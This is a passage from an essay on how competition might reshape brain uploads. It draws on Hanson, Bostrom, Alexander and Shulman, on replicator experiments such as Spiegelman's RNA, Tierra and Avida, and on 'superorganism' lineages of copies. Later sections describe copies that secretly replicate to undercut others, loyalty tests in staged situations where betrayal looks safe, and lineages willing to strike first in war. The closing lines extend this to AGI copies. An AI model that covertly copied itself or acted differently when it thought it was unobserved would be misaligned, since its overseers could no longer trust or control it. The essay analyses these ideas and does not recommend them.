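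Uploads might never get a place in such an economy. Hanson expected them to arrive before human-level artificial intelligence (AI), and wrote that their era would end once such AI ran at a competitive cost. Alexander objected that engineers usually build something new before they can copy the biological version. Car makers used combustion instead of imitating muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. He also thought Hanson applied a double standard. Hanson set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, and relied on experts he had asked informally, whose answers implied a wait of centuries. Yet he accepted an estimate of about a century for uploads without asking neuroscientists. In October 2026 the order of events looks much more like Alexander's. AI systems write software and do other paid office work, though people still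 supervise much of it, while brain emulation has not got beyond flies and pieces of mouse brain. AI does not yet meet Hanson's condition across all jobs, but it would probably have to stall for a long time for uploads to arrive first. If it doesn't stall, modules for arithmetic, language and planning will be on sale before anyone is uploaded, and uploads will have to compete with them from the start.

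### Conscious minds that only work

Bostrom calls his other scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Here the uploads remain conscious but give up humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy and everything else that people do for its own sake. People enjoy these activities because doing so helped their ancestors, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will help uploads. The most competitive uploads might be those that do endless, intense and repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He calls conscious minds that keep such interests eudaemonic agents, and in this scenario minds without those interests outcompete them.

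Bostrom also warns against judging the uploads' future by what people want now, because human preferences are not adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, and hardly anyone does. Selection has not yet given men that desire, but it could work much faster on uploads.

Hanson thinks that competition would preserve much more of ordinary human life than this. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human habits and mental abilities evolved because they were useful, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start from scratch. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to those who also build alliances,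 which love and sex can strengthen.

His evidence comes from people, who each have to do their own resting, and copying changes this. Hanson's book gives figures for mental fatigue, which Alexander quotes: performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent per minute of rest. Workers therefore need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks. But suppose an upload takes a holiday every day, and each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers constant holidays and starts work cheerfully. The uploads' brains still need leisure, as Hanson says, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of them are working. The method works only for jobs that a copy can finish or hand over within a day, because whatever the copies learn is lost when they are deleted.

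The point about alliances has a different weakness. An office worker who is good at politics may get promoted ahead of a colleague who does more work, which benefits that worker but not necessarily the company. If every worker belongs to the same lineage and the lineage cares about its total income, nobody gains when one copy outmanoeuvres another. Such a lineage might keep love between two uploads who work well together, but not office intrigue.

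Alexander also expects engineers to alter the workers' minds directly. High doses of some antidepressants already suppress sexual desire. Stimulants improve concentration, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An engineer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one region of an uploaded brain, with no body to harm and a saved copy to restore if the mind broke down. An upload whose thoughts kept drifting from a contract to philosophy would get a larger dose. These changes require little understanding of how the brain thinks, so they could fall within the limited tweaks that Hanson allows. A reader of Hanson's reply suggested that researchers who made one upload slightly more efficient could license the change to a whole industry and collect perhaps 5 per cent of its wages until somebody developed a better one.

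Hanson doubts that such thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early upload era, but he offers no assurances about the long term. Bostrom is concerned with the long term, so they may disagree less than it seems. Uploads might fall in love and gossip for the first few subjective centuries, while nobody knew how to do without these habits, and then gradually stop.

### Whether showing off could save art and humour

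Play and art could survive if they were useful as advertisements. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because it is a burden that a sick bird couldn't grow and carry. Some biologists explain a good deal of human behaviour in the same way. Writing poetry or giving expensive parties may show that a person has intelligence, allies or money to spare. If uploads also needed to prove such things, competition might favour those who joked and sang. Bostrom extends the idea to consciousness, which might be a reliable sign of some other valuable quality.

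Poverty alone would not rule this out. Wild peacocks put on displays without having any wealth, and Bostrom notes that people were already doing apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, long before anyone was rich. He gives three reasons to doubt the hope but can't rule it out.

Many of the extravagant displays in nature exist to attract mates. Uploads reproduce by copying, so they don't have that motive, but others remain. Bostrom quotes an author who counts road-building and the Moon landings among the displays by which nations compete for prestige. Lineages of uploads that wanted allies or customers might have similar reasons to impress each other.

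His argument about auditing seems stronger. Lenders today rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify what they found. An honest upload could then prove her qualities using far fewer resources than writing poetry would take. Copying makes testing easier still, because an employer can test a lawyer by running a copy of her for an hour on a real contract. Display would survive mainly between rivals who had no auditor they both trusted, or for qualities that no short test could show, such as loyalty over many years.

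Even if uploads kept showing off, the displays might not be worth having. A signal only has to be hard to fake, so it need not be beautiful or funny. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Gang violence can also be a way to prove toughness. A lineage might advertise its wealth by running a million machines on meaningless calculations. Bostrom leaves open whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

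### Whether life at subsistence would be good

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argued that an upload could be poor and still live well. She might have to work long hours to pay for her hardware, but she need not suffer pain, hunger, cold or sickness, and her surroundings could look luxurious. He also distinguished poverty from slavery, since most people in history were poor but, in his view, did not live like slaves. Another commenter replied that luxury makes people happier only up to a point, and that uploads distracted by it would be outcompeted by those indifferent to it. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting.

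He is probably right about the surroundings. A view of the sea takes little compute, and an upload can enjoy it while she drafts a contract. Pleasures that take nothing away from work could survive selection, which might even favour them if they helped her keep working. Pleasure in the work itself would be the most likely to survive. Selection would act against pleasures that take up time she could sell, such as an evening with friends, unless they later made her productive enough to make up for the lost work.

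Alexander accepts that the uploads would mostly be happy, because employers would copy people who love hard work and don't miss their leisure. He finds such a world difficult to criticise on utilitarian grounds, but points out that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He would defend present human values, though he admits they are provincial and arbitrary. Hanson asks critics to look at the uploads' lives from the inside first, as parents should learn about a child's life before disowning her. He notes that foragers despised farming and farmers despised industry. His advice is sensible, but competition would have filled this world with minds that approve of it whether or not their lives were good by any other standard.

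A deeper objection to Hanson's optimism is that selection favours uploads who agree to be copied, keep working and don't give up, and an upload can do all of these without being happy. Somebody can go on living from duty or fear of death while judging that her life has been bad, and an addict can crave a drug that she no longer enjoys. The person who agrees to the copying may also not care how the copy feels. In Hanson's 1994 example, the lawyer consents because she expects her copy to find life worth living. But another commenter on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that an egoist who didn't identify with her copies might consent without any assurances about them. Her copies could fill a profession as easily as those of someone who loved her work, provided that they did the work.

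Hanson could answer that the copies want to live and that their wishes deserve respect, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit makes this less convincing. Suppose someone gives you a drug that brings no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for more, and you have a free supply for life. You satisfy a strong desire every day, so a theory that measures a good life by adding up satisfied desires implies that the drug has improved yours, which *Life satisfaction and its discontents* calls hard to believe. Parfit's alternative is to count only "global" desires, which concern one's life as a whole. That works for people today, since most don't want to be addicts. It may not help with uploads, because selection can shape global desires too. A lineage could come to want a life of constant work, and approve of it on reflection, without enjoying any of it.

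The uploads would not necessarily be miserable. *Superintelligence 18* summarises considerations from Bostrom's 2014 book that bear on the question without deciding it. Employers would select people who like to work, and injury and other present causes of unhappiness might disappear. But it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder, and so whether competition would preserve it. Competition would favour frightened uploads if fear of deletion produced one per cent more work than contentment, but uploads might be very contented if contentment were more productive. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that biological minds occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, and that mass-produced digital minds could collectively enjoy vast benefits. Human limits on how good or bad a life can feel might not apply to uploads.

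Engineers might alter uploads' minds directly rather than leave the matter to selection. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes people who edit their desires to feel slightly better, again and again, until they are permanently blissful and do only the minimum needed to survive. Uploads who did this would soon lose their jobs. Alexander is more worried about employers who control their workers' reward centres, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation, and could make the assigned task the only thing that felt worth doing. Hanson expects little slavery among uploads because it would hardly be profitable when wages are so low, but Alexander thinks this control would go further than slavery, since the workers would not even want anything else. They might also have agreed to it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* observed that an upload about to run out of money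 could accept extensive changes to her mind in return for little more than a promise that she won't be left in pain.

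## What replicators shed in test tubes and in computers

Nobody can observe whether uploads would give up humour or arithmetic under competition. The nearest experiments use much simpler replicators, such as short computer programs and strands of viral RNA (a molecule that carries genes, as DNA does). Selection stripped away almost everything in some of these experiments and built up abilities that the first replicator lacked in others, mostly because the experimenters rewarded different things.

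### A virus with nothing to do but multiply

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They used RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. This RNA normally carries the code for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. They put it in a tube with chemical building blocks and a supply of the enzyme, and after twenty minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times, gradually cutting the interval to five minutes, so strands that finished copying early had more descendants in the next tube.

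After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced infectious RNA. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length and were producing new strands 15 times as fast. Shortening accounts for a factor of about six, because each new strand needed only 17 per cent of the material. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster synthesis, which suggests that the short strands also worked better with the enzyme. Random fragments of the virus can't complete the copying, so the surviving strands were not arbitrary pieces of it.

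Kaj Sotala uses this experiment as a model for minds in *Technology will destroy human nature*. He argues that organisms are shaped by constraints in their environment and lose features when a constraint disappears, as fish in dark caves lose their sight. People have had no way to merge their minds, rewrite their desires or buy in their thinking. Once technology makes these things possible, he expects people who refuse them to lose out to people who don't. If enough constraints go, the winners will be the mental equivalent of "Spiegelman's monster", the nickname for the shortened RNA. (Sotala writes that it shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. But 17 per cent of 4,500 is 765, and each transfer covered several generations, because the strands had to multiply about twelvefold to make up for the dilution.)

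The experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly remove functions that have stopped mattering. It is weaker evidence about which functions would stop mattering for uploads. The experimenters supplied the RNA's enzyme, whereas an upload has to earn the rent on her hardware, and a lawyer who deleted her knowledge of contract law to save memory would soon have no income. The test tube is more like a world where somebody pays for as many copies as possible without caring what they do.

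Every extra base delayed the next strand of RNA, but copying an upload's file takes little time compared with a working life. A memory that an upload never uses only takes up storage. The expense of that storage might matter to an upload living at subsistence, but selection against the memory would be much weaker than selection against a useless gene in the test tube.

### Tierra's shrinking programs

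*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for the same resources as uploads would. The biologist Thomas Ray gave it room for 60,000 instructions and started it with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, which took just over 800 steps. Its descendants soon filled most of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make space, starting mainly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random changes to the code produced new variants.

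A single changed bit could produce a much shorter program. The change made a marker in the middle of the code read as the end marker, so the program copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring had no copying routine of its own, but it could run the routine of a full-length neighbour. Ray calls such programs parasites, though they harmed their hosts only by competing with them. They couldn't replace the hosts, because when hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and the reaper deleted them. The hosts then recovered.

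Other programs evolved that took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some of their descendants shrank to 61 instructions by depending on each other, so that they could copy themselves only when they were next to a similar program. Then cheaters of 27 instructions appeared between cooperating programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other. Ray also lists the code of a program of only 22 instructions that could copy itself without help and took 146 steps to make its first copy.

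Programs shrank when Tierra gave each the same processor time, because a short program had less to copy. In other runs, Ray allotted processor time in proportion to length, which removed this advantage. Programs then stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time (more than a billion executed instructions in one run) before abruptly growing to between 400 and 800. When he favoured long programs, programs in one run grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

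A government that gave every upload the same allowance of compute would repeat the rule that made Ray's programs shrink. The uploads that needed the least compute to run would have the most left over for copying themselves. An allowance in proportion to need would remove that advantage, but also any reason to use less compute. A basic income of compute could therefore strengthen selection for minds that need little of it, though it might seem a defence against that selection, if every mind received the same amount and could spend it on copying.

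Selection for speed did not always make the programs simpler. Ray's *Complex Structures* describes eight runs that began with the same 82-instruction program and ended with programs of 23 to 43 instructions. The longest of these was the most efficient for its size, using 3.3 processor cycles per instruction copied, compared with about 5 for the shortest programs and 8.4 for the ancestor. It saved cycles by copying three instructions before each check on whether it had finished, which made its code more intricate. It needed 143 cycles to reproduce, compared with 688 for the ancestor, though a simpler program of 24 instructions needed only 95.

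Running these systems for longer did not seem to change them much further. Uploads that began as copies of one person might likewise end up with different shortcuts, depending on which change happened to come first. An upload that did more work per unit of compute might also be more complicated than the original person in some respects without being any more like her.

### When complicated abilities evolve

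A later system called Avida let programs earn processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability could arise. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do no other calculation. A program earned extra processor time by performing any of nine logical operations on its input numbers. The simplest operations doubled its processor time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and reports every position where they agree.

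Programs that could perform EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations with all nine rewards. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, even though an average of 21.5 million different programs arose in each, compared with 12.2 million in the first 50. Without rewards for simpler operations, selection did not preserve the pieces from which programs could have built EQU. No particular piece was essential. When Lenski and colleagues withdrew the rewards for only one or two simpler operations, 34 per cent of populations still evolved EQU.

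They also analyzed the first program to perform EQU in one of the populations. Replacing any one of 35 of its 60 instructions with a blank destroyed this ability. The ability still survived to the end of the experiment, because programs that lost it also lost most of their processor time.

This is the most encouraging of these results for anyone who hopes uploads will keep complicated human abilities. It fits Hanson's view that competition would preserve habits that help people work. Uploads would also start with these abilities, and keeping an ability is easier than evolving it from nothing.

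But the experiment may have made useful traits easier to keep than they would be in an upload economy. Avida gave longer programs more processor time to make up for the extra instructions they had to copy, while uploads would have to pay for any extra compute they used. And few human traits could bring a reward close to 32-fold. If a sense of humour made a lawyer 1 per cent more productive but used 2 per cent more compute, selection would work against it even though it was useful.

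Programs could lose rewarded abilities too. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 made the program lose at least one simpler operation that its parent could perform. EQU's much larger reward outweighed the loss. Similarly, an upload's patience with slow colleagues might have some market value and still disappear if the easiest way to make her a better negotiator also damaged it.

### Fast copiers that break easily

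Some biologists doubt that digital experiments reveal much about living species. Olson (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, acknowledges these doubts but points out that biologists have later confirmed some digital results in living systems. His example is a 2001 experiment by Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues, who called their result "survival of the flattest".

They took 40 different ancestral programs and let two populations evolve from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the winner from the population with fewer mutations copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as the winner from the other population. They then made the two winners from each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won when mutations were rare, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once mutations were common enough.

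Suppose a fast program makes 150 copies in the time a slow one makes 100, but the fast program has 20 instructions where an error would ruin the copy, while the slow one has 10. If each instruction has a 1 per cent chance of an error, the fast program leaves about 123 sound copies and the slow one 90. At 6 per cent, the fast program leaves 44 and the slow one 54. Caltech describes the fast type as sitting on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction leads sharply downhill, and the slow type as sitting on a lower, broader one. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) found that under heavy mutation, programs evolved so that vital sections of their code depended less on each other, which often made the programs somewhat slower.

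Because computers can copy files exactly, competition among uploads would seem to favor the fast and fragile. Even a mind trimmed so closely that any further change would drive it mad could spread if nothing changed it. Fragility would matter little in the hour-long copies that Hanson expects to do most of the work, since they would have little time to change. But uploads that ran for decades would change as they lived and as engineers added tweaks and new modules, so they might keep some spare detail that looked wasteful in a short test.

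### Bacteria that depend on their neighbours

Bostrom's outsourcing scenario has a closer parallel in the sea. Some of the most abundant ocean bacteria have very small genomes. *Pelagibacter* has about 1.3 million base pairs of DNA, less than a third as many as the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One explanation, genome streamlining, is that nutrients are so scarce in the open ocean that bacteria benefit from not using them to make unneeded DNA. Selection can act on such a small benefit because the populations are so large.

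Some of these bacteria also lack functions they need. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium, has no gene for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Hydrogen peroxide in seawater can kill it, but other microbes remove enough to protect it. According to the Black Queen hypothesis, bacteria tend to lose a function that uses up resources when some of the benefit leaks out to neighbours, because a cell that stops performing the function still benefits from neighbours that perform it. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players usually try to avoid.

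If every cell stopped removing the peroxide, all would suffer, so the loss spreads only until the cells that still remove it gain more from keeping the function than from dropping it. Tierra's parasites faced a similar limit when they ran out of hosts. Outsourcing among uploads could work the same way, with most minds giving up arithmetic and a few suppliers keeping it.

The supplier of an arithmetic module would charge for it, though, while bacteria get their protection free. This would make outsourcing slower to start but perhaps more stable, since payment gives the supplier a reason to continue. A mind that relied on the module would be in danger if the supplier failed or raised its price. *Prochlorococcus* can't grow back a lost gene when its neighbours disappear, but an upload could restore a saved copy if she could afford to run it. However, the parallel gives us no reason to expect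 that consciousness or play would survive. Some microbes always remove hydrogen peroxide because the others would die if none did, but an economy might not need anyone to be conscious.

### When crude perception is good enough

*The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) uses mathematics and simulations to study how exactly a mind needs to represent the world, which none of these experiments measures. "Lossy" compression saves space by permanently discarding information. The paper models an organism whose environment can be in any of *N* states, and which is penalized for mistaking one state for another. The penalty is large for mistaking a tiger for a bush, but may be zero for mistaking a tiger for a lion, because the right response to both is to run. Telling more states apart takes more memory and processing.

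Let *D* be the average penalty the organism accepts, and *R*(*D*) the smallest amount of information, in bits, that keeps the penalty that low. The organism does best when it minimises

*D* + *R*(*D*)/*β*

where *β* is higher the more cheaply it processes information. The result depends on *d*<sub>min</sub>, the penalty for the most harmless mistake it can make. If the organism accepts an average penalty above *d*<sub>min</sub>, its need for memory levels off as the world becomes more complicated. New states keep appearing, but so do harmless confusions, and it can treat many states as one.

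In their simulations, an organism could reduce hundreds of states to a few dozen categories and still suffer only 1 per cent of the harm that random guessing would cause. For one type of environment, they calculate that 6.6 bits, or about a hundred categories, are enough for this accuracy however many states there are. This result holds even if some mistakes are extremely harmful, provided that enough others are harmless.

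An organism that needs an average penalty below *d*<sub>min</sub> gets no such saving. Its information costs grow at least as fast as

(1 − *D*/*d*<sub>min</sub>) log₂ *N*

If an organism accepts half of *d*<sub>min</sub>, the number of categories it needs grows at least with the square root of *N*. A world with a hundred times as many states requires about ten times as many categories. Marzen and DeDeo therefore expect organisms in increasingly complicated environments to end up near the threshold, where they can barely make the finest distinctions.

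For uploads, a higher rent on compute would have the same effect as a lower *β*, making the best mind to run a cruder one. The model also suggests that a cruder upload could still operate a reactor carefully, by keeping every distinction that prevents an accident and blurring the rest. This weakens the argument that dangerous work would protect exact uploads from being replaced by cruder ones. However, engineers would first have to find out which distinctions matter, and they would have the least evidence about the rarest accidents.

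Whether a confusion is harmless depends on who sets the penalties. If an employer pays only for contracts, an uploaded lawyer could confuse two childhood holidays, or two old friends, without any loss to the employer. A compression that was nearly perfect by the employer's standard could remove much of what made her a particular person. Marzen and DeDeo's results are theoretical, and they assume, among other things, that all states of the world are equally likely. But this point depends only on the fact that selection acts against errors according to how much they harm the copier.

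### What strands and short programs cannot do

In every experiment described here, selection kept traits that helped the replicators reproduce and removed or failed to build those that didn't. The same would probably happen to uploads, because selection requires only variation, copying and unequal success. It is much less certain how quickly uploads would lose traits, or how many they would lose.

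Unlike RNA, an upload could foresee where her changes were leading. If she knew that outsourcing her judgement would eventually leave nothing of her, she could refuse the first step, or save money to pay for what she wanted to keep. But foresight protects a trait from selection only if the upload can afford to keep it or can persuade competitors to take on the same expense.

Saved copies also offer some protection. Mills and colleagues froze a sample at every stage and could regrow any of them, and Ray's system automatically saved new types of program. Uploads could store their original minds in the same way, but storage wouldn't make those minds competitive. If someone put the full viral RNA back into the 74th tube, the short strands would presumably outgrow it again.

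Unlike strands of RNA or Tierra's programs, uploads could also make rules for their competition. Ray changed which programs won by changing how he divided processor time, and Lenski and colleagues evolved complicated programs by rewarding simple operations. But these researchers were outside the competition and had nothing to gain from either result. Uploads would have to agree on rules while competing with each other, and some would benefit from the existing rules.

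Tierra's cooperating programs had no way to tell a cheater from a partner. Uploads could look up each other's records, make contracts and punish anyone who broke them. Copies of the same person could cooperate even more closely, because each would start out knowing almost exactly what the others wanted.

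## Copies that act as one

Copies could cooperate to the point where one gives up its existence for the others. Shulman argues that competition would favour lineages whose members are willing to do this, and that such superorganisms could come to make up most of the upload population. In a January 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared them to social insects and to the cells of a body. He makes his case informally, listing what a lineage could do if its members didn't mind deletion and arguing that the gains would be very large.

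### Working from a saved state

People's output varies a great deal over a day because tiredness, distraction and boredom reduce it and sleep stops it. If a lineage starts every short job from an upload's best saved state and deletes the copy afterwards, as Shulman suggests, every copy begins equally alert. He thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour.

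Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose an uploaded lawyer works twelve hours of each subjective day, as Hanson expects uploads to do, and averages 80 per cent of her peak productivity. She does the equivalent of 9.6 hours of peak work. A machine that ran only fresh copies of her would deliver 24 hours of peak work in the same time, or 2.5 times as much.

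Longer jobs need a new saved state partway through. A dispute might take three hours to read up on, and the contract that settles it might have fifty clauses that each take an hour to write. If fifty copies all read the file and then write one clause each, they need 200 hours in total. If one copy reads it and the lineage then saves her, fifty copies can start from that state, and the total is 53 hours. But all fifty would start with the fatigue of three hours' reading, and none would know what the others were writing.

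Deletion would also make large training experiments affordable. A lineage could make thousands or millions of copies of one lawyer, teach them contract law in different ways, test them all, use the best performer as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. If each round raised output by 5 per cent, fifteen rounds would double it. Without deletion, a lineage that trained a thousand copies in a round would have to keep paying rent for the 999 that did less well.

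Shulman extends this to changes in the emulation software that imitate drugs, surgery or different genes. He expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, which would mean a great deal of suffering if uploads are conscious. Some discoveries might work only on copies of the person who served as the subject, so rivals couldn't use them and the lineage's lead would grow with every round.

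A lineage that improves one of its workers has to limit her copies to profit from the improvement. Suppose other uploads sell a day's work for $10, which just covers their rent, and the improved upload does two days' work a day on the same machine, so each day's work costs her $5. If her lineage copied her without limit, the price would fall to $5 and the copies would earn only their rent. If it kept the copies few enough to hold the price near $10, they would earn almost $5 above rent on each day's work, which they could spend on further experiments.

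Any one copy could then gain by secretly copying itself and undercutting the others. The law could forbid this, as it does with software, but Shulman expects piracy to be more tempting than it is now, because labour makes up a much larger share of business costs than any program does. Copies who care only about the lineage's total income would have no reason to cheat.

All of this requires the copies to stay loyal. Shulman proposes that examiners test a saved upload exhaustively before anyone relies on it. They could put copies of the upload in staged situations, perhaps ones where betrayal looks safe, and monitor the software while the copies decide what to do. Once a version has passed, the lineage could run any number of copies of it and replace each one before experience can change its loyalties.

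Accurate copying is a competitive advantage because a lineage can learn about its other copies by testing one only if they match. But exact copying also preserves the values of whichever version the lineage saved, and those values might come from fifteen rounds of training or from one morning when the upload was unusually obedient. Any weakness would be preserved too. An enemy who stole a copy could try one argument after another on it, restarting it after each failure. An argument that finally worked would probably work on every other copy.

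### Why a copy might accept deletion

Parfit, who devised the thought experiment about the addictive drug, also argued that survival matters because of psychological links to a future person, not because of personal identity. That person may be directly connected to you, for instance by remembering your experiences, or linked to you by overlapping chains of strong connections of this sort. In his teletransporter case, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought that he dies.

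The traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to his departure. A lawyer who faces deletion after an hour's work leaves only other copies, who share her memories up to the moment when the lineage saved her. Shulman acknowledges that the survey didn't ask about this case. Nothing in the lawyer's last hour affects the next copy's mind, so she can take less comfort from Parfit's account than the traveller can. She would need a looser view, in which having someone very like her carry on is enough, or Hanson's view that she is only forgetting an hour.

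A copy who thought deletion was death might still accept it for a cause. In Shulman's example, a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions by their consequences might agree to be replaced by an upload who would do more good.

Even a selfish upload has a reason to make her copies care about each other. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. She would want each to give up $1 whenever this gave the other $2. So before splitting, she would try to train herself to care about her future fellow copies as much as about herself. Shulman suggests using the same large experiments to find out how to do this, but nobody knows whether training can change a person that much.

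### Outbidding rivals and surviving a war

When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a small lead in efficiency can price rivals out, and a superorganism's lead might be large. Suppose a machine rents for $10 a day and a day's work sells for $10. If a superorganism gets 2.5 times as much work out of each machine and expands until its profit disappears, the price of a day's work falls to $4. An upload who lives on her wage is then $6 short of her rent every day. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could overwhelmingly dominate an unregulated market.

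This conflicts a little with his point about restraint. If a lineage limited its numbers to keep the price near $10, ordinary uploads could pay their rent. They would struggle to pay it once a second superorganism with a similar lead began to compete with the first.

A country could ban such methods, but Shulman thinks a rival that allowed them might soon have far more economic and military power, because its economy could double every few weeks. The rival might also take risks in war that other countries would refuse. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants.

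Attacking uploads who care about their own survival each face a 90 per cent chance of death. Members of a superorganism would regard the same loss as ordinary deletion, and the survivors could replace the dead as they built new machines from the resources they captured. If hardware doubled every three weeks, a tenth of the population could return to its original size in about ten weeks.

Backups narrow the difference between self-concerned uploads and a superorganism. Self-concerned uploads could store recent copies of themselves out of reach of the weapons. If they trusted somebody to restart those copies, they would expect to lose a few minutes of memory and wait some weeks to run again. A superorganism would probably still be more willing to strike, but the attack would be very expensive because the superorganism would lose most of its machines. Hanson also expects uploads to fear the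 destruction of war even if they don't fear death.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that shared values can improve coordination, though perhaps not by much, and thinks they are hard to achieve and maintain. Successful systems usually have them only on a small scale. A single brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and a team or a firm has more unified values than a nation. He argues that even if uploads gained from sharing values more widely, their organisations should become only somewhat larger than ours, far short of one organisation covering the world.

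The pattern may partly reflect obstacles that copying removes. Members of a family have different genes and memories, and a firm cannot reset its employees each morning to the state they were in when it hired them. The body supports Shulman's argument better, because its trillions of cells have nearly identical genes and cooperate, and many die for its benefit. But bodies must constantly suppress cells that multiply uncontrollably, and they still get cancer.

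Hanson suspects that Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. He doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. For example, a lawyer who spends ten years on fraud cases may learn to distrust people, and that distrust is part of both her skill and her character.

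Shulman's method avoids this problem by copying the whole mind and never running it for long. Hanson objects that such a lineage would innovate much less. There may be no easy way to merge copies adapted to different tasks into one mind that keeps everything they learned. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist.

A lineage could save a separate specialist for each trade, but the specialists would have spent years apart and might no longer want the same things. It would also have to replace its saved versions as the world changed. If each replacement had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a disloyalty that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such failure in a hundred replacements would be 63 per cent.

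Hanson also thinks that making people even more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped them to fit into loyal teams. This argument seems weaker than his point about learning. Evolution also kept people partly selfish because their genes differ from their teammates', a conflict that copies of one person don't have.

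In his view, uploads could easily get most of Shulman's gains through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers often outcompeted them, but this competition did not require them to share values. An upload could agree, before making a copy, that the copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay. This would select to some extent for people who accept such terms peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to their lineage. Uploads would need property rights anyway to keep other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights between copies of one person would take little extra effort.

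Contracts can probably ensure that a copy is deleted, since whoever runs the machine can stop the copy at the agreed time. A promise not to leak an improvement or make secret copies is harder to enforce, especially against a copy with no property for a court to take. Hanson's book offers a partial way to protect secrets. Short-lived copies of two different uploads could meet in a sealed "safe", where one explains her secret to the other. They then send out a single bit, meaning yes or no. This tells the second upload whether she would agree with the first if she knew the secret, without revealing it.

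### Where Hanson and Shulman agree

In a note added to his reply, Hanson accepts that training will have some efficient scale, at which copies of one intensely trained upload do all the work in some range of tasks. These copies would share values more easily and so coordinate a little better. He sees no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

In *The Age of Em*, lineages borrow money, accept liability and negotiate over work as units, and they avoid situations in which their members would argue or compete. Hanson expects members to trust their lineage more than people now trust an identical twin. In passages of the book that Caplan quotes in Econlib, members of a large lineage can turn to billions of "super-twins" for help, and copies who split up to carry out a shared plan are likely to feel they are all the same person. Caplan objects that if uploads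 are like robots, they will identify mainly with their owners' interests.

But Hanson's uploads usually copy whole teams at once, and the members of a team think in different ways. In large labour markets, teammates start and stop together and spend most of their social life with each other. He expects most uploads to take their lineage for granted and identify more actively with their job and team. An upload might then be more willing to sacrifice for a few other people she has always worked with than for a million copies of herself. Hanson also expects uploads to need strong rules against lineage favouritism, which he thinks would cause them more trouble than family favouritism causes people now.

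The rest of the disagreement depends largely on how fast copies' values diverge as they learn, and how easily a test can detect the change. Researchers could start measuring both soon after the first successful upload. They could put a thousand copies of one person through different careers and see how much each would give up for the others. If copies stayed loyal through decades of separate work, a lineage could have both specialists and shared values, and Hanson's strongest objection would fail. If they drifted apart within a year, superorganisms might be limited to short, routine jobs.

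### How large a group with one goal could grow

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that shared goals could remove most of what limits the size of companies. He is writing about copies of an artificial general intelligence, but the argument also applies to loyal copies of an upload. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more output, and when two monopolies merge they can supply each other at cost. Companies eventually stop growing because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of employees. Managers must monitor workers whose goals differ from the company's, and workers hide information or spend effort looking good.

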